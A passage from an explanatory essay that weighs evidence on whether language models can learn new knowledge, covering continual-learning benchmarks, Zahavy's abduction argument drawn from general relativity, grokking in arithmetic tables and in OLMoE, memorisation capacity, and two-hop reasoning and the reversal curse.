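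Byrnes answers that the learning would then come from the loop, which runs a real learning algorithm, and not from imitation. This is correct, but it narrows his conclusion a great deal. Someone who claims that more iterations will produce new knowledge may well have such a loop in mind. Byrnes also doubts that a closed group of language models could develop useful new concepts and train themselves on them, but he treats that as a separate claim and does not try to settle it now.

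His argument therefore applies to more attempts and longer runs with fixed weights. Even in those cases, it rules out only knowledge that requires many new concepts, each built on the last. He accepts that models can combine familiar concepts in ways nobody has tried, and he says this already lets them do hours of programming work without learning anything new. His argument doesn't rule out a proof that uses known mathematics in a new way.

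### Tests of continual learning

If fixed weights prevented all learning from experience, a system that remembers its earlier work should do no better than one that starts fresh each time. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in six fields, including software engineering and forecasting disease outbreaks. In one task, a model answers forty questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing table names. It may use up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

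Their measure of learning is:

gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

A system that saves 20% of its queries when it starts fresh and 40% when it has memory has a gain of 0.20 / 0.80, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context window, averaged a gain of 25.4% across the six fields. When the same model kept a notepad instead, the gain fell to 18.2%. ACE, a more elaborate system for managing memories, had a gain of 8.6% and the highest cost of any system. Models often failed to correct early mistakes even after feedback showed that they were wrong. So fixed weights allow some learning, but even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement, and programs designed to manage memory tended to reduce the gain.

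*Learning on the Job* (2026) is more favourable to fixed weights. It reports that agents can learn from the feedback they get in ordinary use, and that the lessons one model stores also help other models. Stored notes can evidently help a model whose weights have never changed. But a model can use a note about a company's refund policy because it already knows what a refund is.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is a larger test but provides less evidence about learning. It has 120 professional tasks of five levels each. An agent must pass one level to reach the next, and later levels build on earlier work. Claude Opus 5, the best of 17 combinations of model and surrounding program, passed 42.2% of the levels with one submission each, and 47.7% in a run where it got feedback and a second try. These scores are not clear evidence of poor learning, because an agent that fails one level also fails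 every later level of that task, and a submission must meet every requirement on a list of about 27. The paper does not compare agents that keep their memory with agents that lose it between tasks, and says this comparison would be needed to measure the value of what an agent retains.

None of these three tests compares notes with changes to the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) does, using eight methods and mostly the same small model, Qwen3-8B. Some methods rewrite the model's instructions or notes and leave the weights fixed. Others change the weights through RL or through self-distillation, which trains the model on new examples while pulling it towards its own earlier outputs. The researchers tried the methods in four situations:

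| What changes | Rewriting instructions or notes | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The subject: tool use, then finance, then biology | One method gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it during biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score in all three |
| Facts: monthly changes to Wikipedia | Best score on changed facts (0.24 out of 1), but unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | Self-distillation fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on unchanged facts; RL adapted without this trade-off |
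| The market: company filings from 2015 to 2020, used to predict whether the share price will rise | Accuracy on future years fell | Self-distillation reached about 62% on future years, from a start near 50%; RL got worse |
| The agent's own earlier actions, in three-step email tasks | Notes raised a 32-billion-weight model from 32.4% to 46.5% | Training on a stronger model's successful runs raised the small model from 0 to 40% |

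This partly supports Byrnes's view. Instructions were quick to change but tended to lose their gains when the subject changed, and only methods that changed the weights accumulated skill across subjects. But notes did help in the email tasks, and self-distillation, which changes the weights, damaged facts that should have stayed the same. The study also ran its small model without chain of thought in the main comparisons, and Byrnes's critics rely on chain of thought, so the study can't settle their dispute.

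All these tests use concepts that models learned well in training, such as databases, email and share prices. Better scores would show that models can adapt to new circumstances, which Byrnes largely grants, but not that a model can learn a science from nothing but a book in its context window.

### New premises and general relativity

Zahavy works at Google DeepMind, where he contributed to AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems. His argument is about where the premises of a theory come from, and it starts with three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished. They can be illustrated with a wet street:

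- Deduction applies a rule to a case. Rain wets the street and it has rained, so the street is wet.
- Induction finds a rule from many cases. The street was wet after every rainfall, so rain wets the street.
- Abduction looks for an explanation. The street is wet, so it has probably rained.

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. The street could also be wet because a pipe burst.

Zahavy says that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but can't do abduction. His definition of abduction includes both finding a familiar cause and inventing a new rule, and models look for familiar causes whenever they suggest why a program has crashed. He also says that the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which a solver works out a hidden rule from two to five examples, require an abductive leap. Leading models now score highly on the first version, but he thinks the puzzles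 leave out the imagined physical experience that guided Einstein. That leaves his claim that models can't invent the new premises of a physical theory.

His case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. By 1907, Newton's theory had passed extremely precise tests. Its main known failure was a drift in Mercury's orbit of about 43 seconds of arc per century, roughly a hundredth of a degree, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. Einstein was dissatisfied for other reasons. His special theory of relativity covered only observers moving at constant speed in a straight line, and Newton's gravity acted instantly across empty space, unlike the electromagnetic fields that physicists had come to accept.

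Einstein's new premise, the equivalence principle, was that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region. He imagined a physicist in a closed box that accelerates through empty space. When she lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates toward them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, as they would on Earth.

It took years to turn this into a theory. In 1912 and 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann found the right way to measure the curvature of spacetime, but rejected it because they wrongly believed it did not reproduce Newton's law for weak gravity. Einstein corrected the mistake in 1915 and presented the final equations that November, a week after announcing that his developing theory explained Mercury's orbit. Arthur Eddington later measured the bending of starlight near the Sun.

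From this history Zahavy argues as follows:

1. Induction improves a theory by reducing its errors.
2. Newton's theory had almost no errors to reduce, so nothing in the data pushed towards a new account of space and time.
3. Deduction works out what premises imply, but it can't supply the premises.
4. Einstein got his premise in a third way, by imagining what a person in the box would feel and looking for an explanation.
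5. Language models have no physical experience to imagine with, so they are "structurally incapable" of this jump.

### From no error signal to no new premises

The second step is right about training, which follows the slope of the loss. A model fitted to the astronomical data of 1907 would have had very little slope left to follow. But a trained language model can produce a hypothesis about gravity by sampling, with no error to correct and no change to its weights. The lack of data prevents checking whether the hypothesis is right, and Einstein also had to wait years for that.

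Contradictions between theories are another kind of signal. Zahavy accepts that a model could plausibly notice the conflict between the constant speed of light and Newton's absolute time, much as it might find a bug in a program. He even calls the idea of giving gravity a field, like electromagnetism's, essentially a deduction. But he still objects that noticing a conflict isn't enough to identify the new premise that will resolve it. This is true, and it is a reason to expect many wrong guesses, but it doesn't show that a right one is impossible.

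Part of the equivalence principle also follows from Newton's own equations. Gravity pulls on an object in proportion to its gravitational mass, while its inertial mass measures how hard it is to accelerate. For an object in free fall:

acceleration = (gravitational mass / inertial mass) × g

where g is the strength of gravity. Experiments had shown the two masses to be equal to within about one part in a billion, so everything falls with acceleration g. In a box that accelerates through empty space at g, released objects also approach the floor at g. Anyone with these equations can deduce that falling objects won't reveal which box they are in. Einstein's leap was to extend this to the whole of physics, including light and clocks.

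Newton's theory also left the equality of inertial and gravitational mass as an unexplained coincidence. A system searching for simpler theories might have tried to eliminate that coincidence, even though the predictions were already accurate. Zahavy replies that general relativity looks simple only in hindsight, and that the mathematics became more complicated first. He thinks a program searching for simplicity might have patched Newton's theory with a hidden planet. His argument is a good reason to doubt a search that accepts only immediate improvements, but a weaker reason to doubt one that keeps several unfinished theories and judges them later.

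His evidence for the role of physical imagination is mostly Einstein's own account, including the remark that words seemed to play no part in his thinking. That account describes how one person reached one theory, and other routes may have been possible. General relativity is also an unusually favourable example for the argument, because so little data required it.

As a remedy, he proposes a world model, a program that simulates how an environment responds to actions. A video generator can show a falling apple because apples usually fall in its training videos. He wants a system in which an AI can intervene, for instance by cutting the cable of a lift and seeing what happens. He cites Genie, a DeepMind model that generates environments a user can control, as a step in this direction. If such a system could supply what is missing, then "structurally incapable" describes models trained on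 text alone, but not necessarily systems that combine a language model with a simulator.

It is less clear that a simulator would have led to Einstein's premise. In a box accelerating upwards, a beam of light hits the far wall slightly closer to the floor than where it started, because the floor rises while the light travels. Under the physics of 1907, a beam crossing a room on Earth would go straight. A simulator built on that physics would therefore have shown a difference between the box and the room, contradicting Einstein's principle. Videos of real rooms wouldn't have helped, since gravity bends light by less than the width of a proton over two metres. Einstein reached the principle through imagination, but he still had to trust it over the accepted physics.

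The argument is stronger against some kinds of iteration than against language models in general. RL needs a score, and so do programs such as DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly changes computer code and keeps the versions that score best. In 1907, replacing Newton's theory would have barely improved a score based on fitting the known data, and more rounds of the same scoring wouldn't have changed that. A system would have needed some other reason to keep working on a replacement, such as a contradiction it was trying to resolve.

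Zahavy thinks current models could still do a lot of science. He says one could plausibly derive general relativity if given the physical assumptions that Einstein had in 1915. By testing which of their assumptions to drop, it might also find the error that delayed Einstein and Grossmann for two years. He thinks both the physical sciences and mathematics need jumps to new premises, but he offers world models as a remedy only for the physical sciences. In mathematics, he thinks a model could prove a famous conjecture from the existing axioms but couldn't come up with the axioms of a new field.

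## Whether longer training turns memorised examples into rules

Byrnes and Zahavy do not rule out a more modest achievement than a new science. With continued training, a model that has memorised a set of examples might find the rule behind them and use it to produce answers that none of the examples contained. Researchers have observed this in networks small enough to analyse in detail. It is much less clear whether it happens in large language models, which see most of their training text only about once.

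### A table with half its cells missing

Addition modulo 97 adds two numbers from 0 to 96 and subtracts 97 if the total is 97 or more, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The full addition table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 cells. Suppose researchers train a network on half of them and keep the other half as a test.

If the network stores the training cells as a lookup table, it answers those correctly and has a 1 in 97 chance of guessing each of the others. If it also learns that the order of the numbers doesn't matter, it scores about 50% on the test, because about half of the missing cells have a mirror image among the training cells. For example, it can answer 50 + 60 if it has seen 60 + 50. If it learns the rule, it answers everything correctly. The training score is perfect in all three cases, so it alone can't show what the network has learned.

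In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers with about 400,000 weights on tables like this one. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. Every number was an arbitrary symbol, so the networks had no information at the start of training that 13 comes after 12.

Their best-known run trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network got nearly all the training cells right in under 1,000 steps, but its score on the missing cells barely moved until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. Most of their runs used batches of 512 cells, and at that size a million steps is roughly 110,000 epochs. Stopping the run at 10,000 steps would have suggested that the network could only memorise.

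The delay was longest when the network trained on barely enough of the table to generalise. When it trained on more of the table, the two scores rose at closer to the same time.

### How the rule replaces the table

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how one such network had learned to add modulo 113. The network, a one-layer transformer trained on 30% of the addition table, represented numbers as rotations around a circle and added them by combining the rotations.

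For example, if 97 numbers are spaced evenly around a circle, each step is 360/97, or about 3.71 degrees. Then 60 is at 222.7 degrees and 50 is at 185.6. Together they make 408.2 degrees, which is one full turn plus 48.2, the position of 13. Going past a full turn subtracts 97.

To choose an answer, the network gives every candidate c a score based on:

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / p)

The two numbers are a and b, p is the size of the clock, and k is how many times the numbers wrap around the circle. The cosine is highest when c is the right answer, but its neighbours on the circle score almost as well, so the network added up cosines for five frequencies (values of k), which all peak together only at the right answer. When the researchers removed any one of the five from the output, the network did much worse. When they removed all the other frequencies, it did slightly better. This is strong evidence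 that the network was using a rule and not a memorised table.

The change was also more gradual than the rise in the test score. The network memorised the training examples until about epoch 1,400. From then until epoch 9,400, the rotation method grew in its weights, but the network's test results stayed poor. The test score rose sharply only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the memorised answers faded.

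Nanda and colleagues attribute the fading to weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It amounts to a penalty on large weights:

total loss = prediction loss + (α / 2) × sum of squared weights

The number α sets the strength of the penalty. A network that already gets every training cell right can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, but this usually takes larger weights, which the penalty discourages. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that training eventually favours whichever method produces more confidence from the same total weight.

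A lookup table incurs a larger penalty with every cell it stores, while the rotation method incurs the same penalty for 1,000 cells as for 9,000. As an invented example, suppose the table's penalty is one unit per cell and the rotation method's is a flat 1,500. The table then has the lower penalty with 500 training cells, and the rotation method has the lower penalty with 4,700. Even in the second case, the network learns the table first because the rotation method takes longer to learn. Further training then shifts weight from the table to the rotation method.

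Further training can also make a network lose a rule it has learned, if the training set is too small. The theory predicted this surprising result, and Varma and colleagues confirmed it. They took a network that had already found the rule and trained it further on a much smaller set of examples. Memorising was now more efficient than using the rule, so the network went back to memorising and failed the test again, which they call ungrokking. When the training set was near the size at which the two methods are equally efficient, a network could settle on a mixture of them, and in one case it scored 83%.

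It is less certain that weight decay itself is essential. Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised without it or some other restraint on the weights, but the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay. Noise from training on small batches may have had a similar effect, since Power and colleagues found that noise helps. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) treats weight decay as a threshold that determines whether the rotation structure forms. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains that the last stretch is so slow because the prediction loss has almost no slope left, which leaves only weight decay to drive the remaining change.

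The delay also depends heavily on the training setup. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. They plotted loss against the overall size of the weights and found that the curve is usually L-shaped for training cases and U-shaped for new cases. A network whose weights are too large can therefore have low loss on training cases but high loss on new ones, and it generalises only after its weights shrink.

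### Evidence from a 7-billion-weight model

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* provides the main evidence from a large model. The study used ten copies of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion weights, saved at even intervals during training. It compared 10,000 passages of training text with 10,000 test questions in each of mathematics, programming, common sense and chemistry.

The researchers counted a passage as memorised from the step at which its loss became low and stayed close to its final value. They briefly trained each saved copy of the model to follow instructions so that it could answer the test questions, and recorded when the answer to each question became correct and stayed correct. They then grouped the passages and questions by these times and matched groups with similar content.

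In the matched groups, test scores jumped some time after the loss on the training passages had levelled off. The researchers call this local grokking because it happened at different times in different groups, rather than across the whole model at once. The model also took longer to generalise on groups it memorised later. In mathematics and programming, it had to memorise more passages than in the other two areas before scores rose sharply.

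The jump itself means little, because the questions were grouped by when the model began to answer them reliably. Each group's score is therefore bound to rise sharply at that point. The researchers also concentrated on questions that the model eventually got right. The delay is more informative, but "memorised" has an unusual meaning here. A model that reads its text only once can have a low loss on a passage it hasn't reached yet, and the researchers acknowledge that earlier studies might have called this generalisation.

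OLMoE was trained on new text the whole time, which is a bigger problem for the claim about iterations. If a score rises long after the loss on some old passages has levelled off, the new passages may be the cause. Power and colleagues trained their networks on the same cells again and again, so new data could not have contributed to their results.

The study offers some evidence that the model reorganises internally. OLMoE sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. The researchers recorded the sequence of experts for each passage and counted how many changes would turn one sequence into another. This number fell after memorisation, which means that different passages were taking more similar routes. It fell as test accuracy rose, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.98, while training loss was a poor predictor of test accuracy. These correlations rest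 on at most ten copies of one model, and almost anything that changes steadily during training will correlate with a rising score. Still, more similar routes are what one would expect if the model were replacing separate memories with common methods.

### When 1.5 million steps were not enough

Barron and White (2025), in *Too Big to Think*, got a much less encouraging result. They trained small models to add and subtract single digits, holding back only 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. The smallest model, with 1,460 weights, got all four right in all ten tries. Three larger models, with between 5,260 and 10.6 million weights, each scored 0 out of 40, although the smallest of the three briefly got a couple of the held-back additions right early in training. They then trained the largest model for 1.5 million steps, and it still scored 0 out of 40.

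That long run is a weak test of grokking because its learning rate was only one millionth. In the usual form of weight decay, each step shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the decay setting, which was 0.1 here. Decay alone would have shrunk the weights by about 14% over 1.5 million steps. With the settings that Nanda and colleagues used, it would have shrunk them by a factor of about 22,000 in the first 10,000 steps.

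The failures of the two medium-sized models are harder to dismiss, because both still failed on the missing sums in a control experiment with the same decay setting and a far higher learning rate. One possible reason is that the task had only 196 training examples. By Varma and colleagues' account, storing so few answers may be more efficient than learning the rule.

Barron and White conclude that a small model generalises because it has no room to memorise. They also found that none of their models could solve the missing sums when the training also included 50 capital cities, and the smallest then got most of the ordinary sums wrong too.

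Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, explain the effect of model size better by treating the outcome as a race between memorising and generalising. To time memorisation separately, they trained networks on tables of random answers, where there is no rule to find. They then timed how long the same networks took to generalise on division.

Half of the division table modulo 97 contains about 31,000 bits of answers. Song and Ye's networks could store roughly 0.785 bits per weight, so about 39,000 weights should be enough to memorise it. Across their tables, networks somewhat larger than the size needed for memorising had room for the answers but found the rule sooner, and generalised without any delay.

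The reason is that memorising is slow when it would take up much of a network's capacity. Where f is the fraction of capacity that the data would fill, Song and Ye found:

epochs to memorise ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 × f)

A dataset that fills a tenth of a network's capacity takes about 37 epochs to memorise, and one that fills half takes about 3,100. Larger networks both memorise and generalise faster, but memorising speeds up more. As size increases, networks therefore go from learning neither the examples nor the rule, to finding the rule at once, to memorising the examples first and finding the rule later. Song and Ye's estimate of the network size at which this delay begins ranked ten different tables almost perfectly, but the delay actually began in networks about a third smaller than predicted.

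The fitted curves also predicted that for clocks with more than about 168 numbers, no size of network would show a delay every time. The limit was approximate, since consistent delays appeared at 173, 181 and 191, but not at 193, 197 or 199. A network that generalises immediately also shows no delay, so failing to grok in this sense can be a good result.

### How much a model can memorise

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models can store by training them on random data, which they can only memorise. GPT-family models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. When trained on ordinary text, they memorised until their capacity was full, then began to generalise, and the amount they had memorised fell.

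At that rate, Llama 3 8B could hold about 29 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits for each of its training tokens. If the result from models with at most 1.5 billion weights also holds for Llama, it began to generalise very early in its training. This would explain why large models show no wide gap between memorising and generalising.

Morris and colleagues also call the start of generalisation "grokking", but they found it by adding data, whereas Power and colleagues kept the data fixed and increased the number of steps. The measurement is therefore good evidence that more text helps, but little evidence about whether more epochs do.

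Models still memorise particular passages. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduce more of their training text word for word as they get larger and as passages occur more often in the data.

### What repetition does to facts

No rule gives a person's date of birth, so a model has to store it. Generalising then only means giving the date when the question uses wording the model hasn't seen before.

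Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models on made-up biographies and tested them on new wordings. The models first learned which answers were common overall, such as the universities that came up often. Their scores then stopped improving, sometimes for thousands of steps, before the models began to learn facts about individuals. With ten times as many people in the data, this plateau lasted about six and a half times as long.

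The models were still learning during the plateau, much as the arithmetic networks were. They were learning to use a person's name when predicting that person's details. When the researchers gave a new model the finished attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, the plateau disappeared. The plateau was also shorter when a few people appeared much more often than the rest. This is decent evidence that training can still be working while the score is flat, although the researchers varied the biographies rather than simply repeating them.

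Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked individual facts in much larger models. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open language model, and added passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, to the training data. Some passages appeared once, while others appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart, either word for word or paraphrased.

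Each time a fact appeared in training, the right answer became more probable, and the gain then faded as a power law in the number of training steps. This means that the gain shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of steps since the last appearance doubles, so forgetting is fast at first and slower later. If a fact comes up too rarely, the model loses most of each gain before the next one, which may be why models know so little about obscure subjects.

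Exact repetition gave a larger boost than paraphrase, but the model forgot what it had learned faster, and by step 2,000 the gains were similar. The model improved least on questions that required combining several sentences of a passage. The researchers also compared versions of the model that had been trained on about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The later versions were no better at learning a new fact, although a model with 7 billion weights was better at it than one with 1 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that long training helps mainly because the model is exposed to more facts more often, not because it becomes better at learning.

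Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many exposures a model needs to store a fact efficiently. Their models learned invented biographies and stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only about 1 bit per weight after 100. A birthday in their data had 67,200 possible values, which is about 16 bits, so storing one took about 8 weights after 1,000 exposures and about 16 after 100.

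The benefit of repetition therefore falls steeply. Models stored one bit per weight after the first 100 exposures, and only one more after the next 900. Allen-Zhu and Li say that training beyond that point may not increase the capacity further. Morris and colleagues found a higher figure, 3.6 bits, but they measured how much random data a model can memorise, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted knowledge that a model can also use to answer questions.

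One epoch can include many exposures to the same fact, though. A large collection of web pages might state a million times that Washington is the capital of the United States. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's datasets, each biography came in 40 versions, so 1,000 exposures took only 25 epochs. A rare fact could need hundreds of epochs to reach 1,000 exposures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, would take a model with about a trillion weights and 100 epochs of training.

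The quality of the surrounding text matters too. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 exposures as they did without the junk. At 1,000 exposures, junk reduced the amount stored by a factor of only 1.3. Putting a special token at the start of the useful text shrank the reduction at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, and took far less training than repeating everything ten times.

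### When more steps produce a rule

Longer training can turn memorised examples into a rule only if there is a rule that the network can find. Power and colleagues trained networks on the short formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, and the networks only memorised their examples, even when given up to 95% of the table. Training was limited to 100,000 steps, so a longer run might have succeeded. Within the same limit, however, networks did learn a clumsier operation that divides when y is odd and subtracts when it is even. How short a rule looks to a mathematician is evidently a poor guide to whether a network will learn it.

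Training also requires enough different examples. Up to a point, extra steps can make up for missing examples, but it can take many more of them. Power and colleagues trained models on a table of ways to reorder five objects. With 25 to 30% of the cells in training, they found that each 1% cut in the data increased the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50%. At that rate, a 5% cut would make training five to eight times as long. Further steps wouldn't help at all below the break-even size that Varma and colleagues describe.

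Finally, something has to discourage memorising. This can be weight decay, a small model, or more data than the model can store. New text supplies new examples and uses up storage, while another epoch of the same text does neither. For a language model, the case for "more iterations" is therefore much stronger when each step brings new text. A proper test of the stronger claim would keep training a language model on a fixed collection of text long after the model had memorised it, with enough weight decay to have an effect, and check whether it eventually got better at new problems. The OLMoE study did not do this, because its model kept getting new text.

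Even a clear success would be limited. Barron and White's smallest model solved all the missing sums by learning to fill gaps in the table it trained on, without learning how to add. When they gave it problems with numbers up to 19, it got none of the additions right and fewer than 5% of the subtractions.

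## Whether models combine facts they learned separately

The networks that learned to add were filling gaps in a single table. Combining knowledge is harder because a model has to derive a third fact from two that appear in different texts, neither of which contains the third. Researchers mostly study the simplest case, in which a question needs two facts. Models often do badly when they have to answer immediately, and much better when they can write down the intermediate step.

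### Two-hop questions

"Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" is a two-hop question. It takes two facts to answer: John Lennon performed *Imagine*, and Yoko Ono was his spouse. Lennon is the bridge entity, since he connects the two facts but the question doesn't name him. With h for the thing the question names, b for the bridge and t for the answer, the rule is:

(h, r₁, b) and (b, r₂, t) together give (h, r₁, r₂, t)

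In this example, r₁ is "performed by" and r₂ is "married to".

A model may answer correctly without joining the facts if it has read a page that mentions both the song and Ono. It may also write out that Lennon performed the song and then recall his wife. Or it may combine the facts before writing anything, finding first Lennon and then Ono in its internal calculations. Researchers often use invented facts to rule out that the model has already read the answer.

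A model that can recall two facts separately can still fail to combine them silently, that is, without writing out the intermediate step. It computes each token in one pass through its layers, from bottom to top, and it tends to store a fact in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose the fact about *Imagine* is in layer 20 and the fact about Lennon's marriage is in layer 10. The model then identifies Lennon only after it has passed layer 10, too late to use the marriage fact. To answer silently, it needs the marriage fact in a layer above the one where it identifies Lennon.

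In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) show that the order in which layers store the facts can't be the whole explanation. If a model spread its facts evenly over its layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order, so it should answer about half the questions. But the models they tested scored no better than chance on pairs of invented facts. They also trained Llama 3 8B to store the first facts in layers 0 to 12 and the second facts in layers 12 to 24, and it still couldn't combine them without writing out the steps.

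### Recalling a fact from the other end

Models can fail to recall even a single fact when a question reverses the order in which they learned it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model further) on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest GPT-3 was right 96.7% of the time when a question gave the description and asked for the name, as in training, but only 0.1% of the time when a question gave the name and asked for the description. When the training facts began with the name instead, the model failed completely at giving the name from the description, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

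Rewording each fact thirty times didn't help models reverse it, and neither did adding other facts in both orders. The same failure also seemed to occur with facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the child only 33% of the time, even with ten tries per question. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. However, models could easily reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

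This matters for the kind of discovery that Patel asked about, in which someone notices that two different things cause the same symptom. A model that starts from one cause can recall the symptom. To get from the symptom to the other cause, it has to recall a fact in reverse, which may be impossible if the training text always named the cause first.

Later work suggests that overcoming this problem takes different training text or a different training method, rather than more of the same training. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens, because many facts are rare. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved results on reversed questions. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026)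 reports that training on both orders makes accuracy nearly equal in the two directions. It attributes the failure to left-to-right prediction, not to difficulty understanding that "parent of" is the inverse of "child of".

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training only on facts stated in the forward direction leaves the model with no preference for the right answer to a reversed question. If real models behave like this one, repeating the same sentences for more epochs won't help. An alternative is a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in blanks anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next token. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) examines why these models have less trouble with reversed questions.

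### A hidden fact in scattered documents

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) reported a more encouraging result. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the distances between well-known cities and a real city given a made-up name. None of the training documents named the real city. Afterwards the model could identify it as Paris and use that to answer other questions, without writing out any reasoning. This was unreliable, though, especially when small models had to learn complicated patterns.

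This result is consistent with the two-hop failures, even though the model drew a conclusion that no single document contained, because training rewards different things in the two tasks. Every distance is a clue to the same hidden fact, so a model that represents the city as Paris will predict all the documents better. Training on the facts about Lennon doesn't reward connecting them, because a model can predict each one perfectly without doing so. *Connecting the Dots* is therefore good evidence that a model can learn the common cause of many observations through training, but weaker evidence that it will connect facts that merely share a name.

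Consistent with this result, Balesni and colleagues found later in 2024 that a model could sometimes combine a newly learned fact with something it already knew, again without written reasoning. They taught it a fact such as "Kevin's favorite programming language is Python" and asked who created Kevin's favorite language.

### Longer training

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) found in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* that small networks can learn to combine facts silently if they train for long enough. They created 2,000 entities with twenty random facts each and set aside 5% of the 40,000 facts. The training data included every fact on its own, even those in the 5%. It also included answers to many two-hop questions, but none that used a fact from the 5%.

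An eight-layer transformer learned the training data in about 14,000 steps. Until then, it had correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions drawn from 95% of the facts. After about fifty times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly. It made no progress on questions that joined two facts from the remaining 5%, even after 2 million steps.

The model learned to join facts by grokking, as with the arithmetic tables, probably again because a rule takes less storage. The training data had 7.2 two-hop answers for each fact outside the 5%, or 273,600 in all. Storing every fact and answer separately takes 313,600 entries, while joining facts takes at most 80,000. Joining requires two copies of the facts, one in the network's lower layers to find the bridge and one in its upper layers to find the answer.

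The need for this second copy also explains the failure. Training leads the network to copy a fact into its upper layers only if some training question uses it as the second fact, and no training question used the 5%. A comparison, such as which of two people is older, doesn't need a second copy, because the network can look up both ages at once. Wang and colleagues found that their networks learned to compare entities they had never compared in training.

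Training on more examples that combine facts also reduced the need for long training. With 18 two-hop answers per fact, the network scored 96.7% on new questions before it had finished learning the training data. Adding more entities at the same ratio did not reduce the training needed. A developer who wants this ability would therefore do better to add text that connects facts than to add more facts or train for more epochs.

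Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separating cases where only one of the two facts came from the 5%. The network eventually improved when that was the first fact, but stayed near chance however long it trained when it was the second.

They also found a more specific reason for the failures. When the network learns a single fact, its lower layers already find the answer and its upper layers only turn that answer into output, so the upper layers get no training in looking up facts about an entity. To test this, the researchers trained the upper layers further on facts from the 5%, this time presented as the network's own internal values. Scores on the failing questions rose substantially, although this extra training contained no two-hop questions.

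### Exposure to connected facts

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar study that used sentences, which are closer to ordinary text than arbitrary symbols are. The researchers invented 100,000 people, each with one friend, one enemy and details such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the biographies. The models recalled 97% of the individual facts but answered only about 1% of questions like "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?"

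The researchers then added text that connected the facts about some of the people. They tried nine versions, in plain sentences or in a database format, with or without the name of the friend. After training on practice questions about three quarters of these people, the models answered questions about the rest:

| Connecting text added to training | Two-hop score, people in that text | Two-hop score, everyone else |
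|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave the friend out | 54% | 1% |
| Database entries that leave the friend out | 71% | 1% |
| Both formats, with and without the friend's name | 76% | 1% |

None of the nine versions helped with people who appeared only in ordinary biographies. A Llama-style model produced the same pattern, and in the experiment without connecting text, a model six times larger did no better. Even the 76% may overstate how well the models combined facts, because the added text had already connected facts about those people. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable method. Scores on three-hop questions, such as the birthday of a friend's enemy, support this, because they stayed at 1 or 2% for everyone, including the people in the connecting text.

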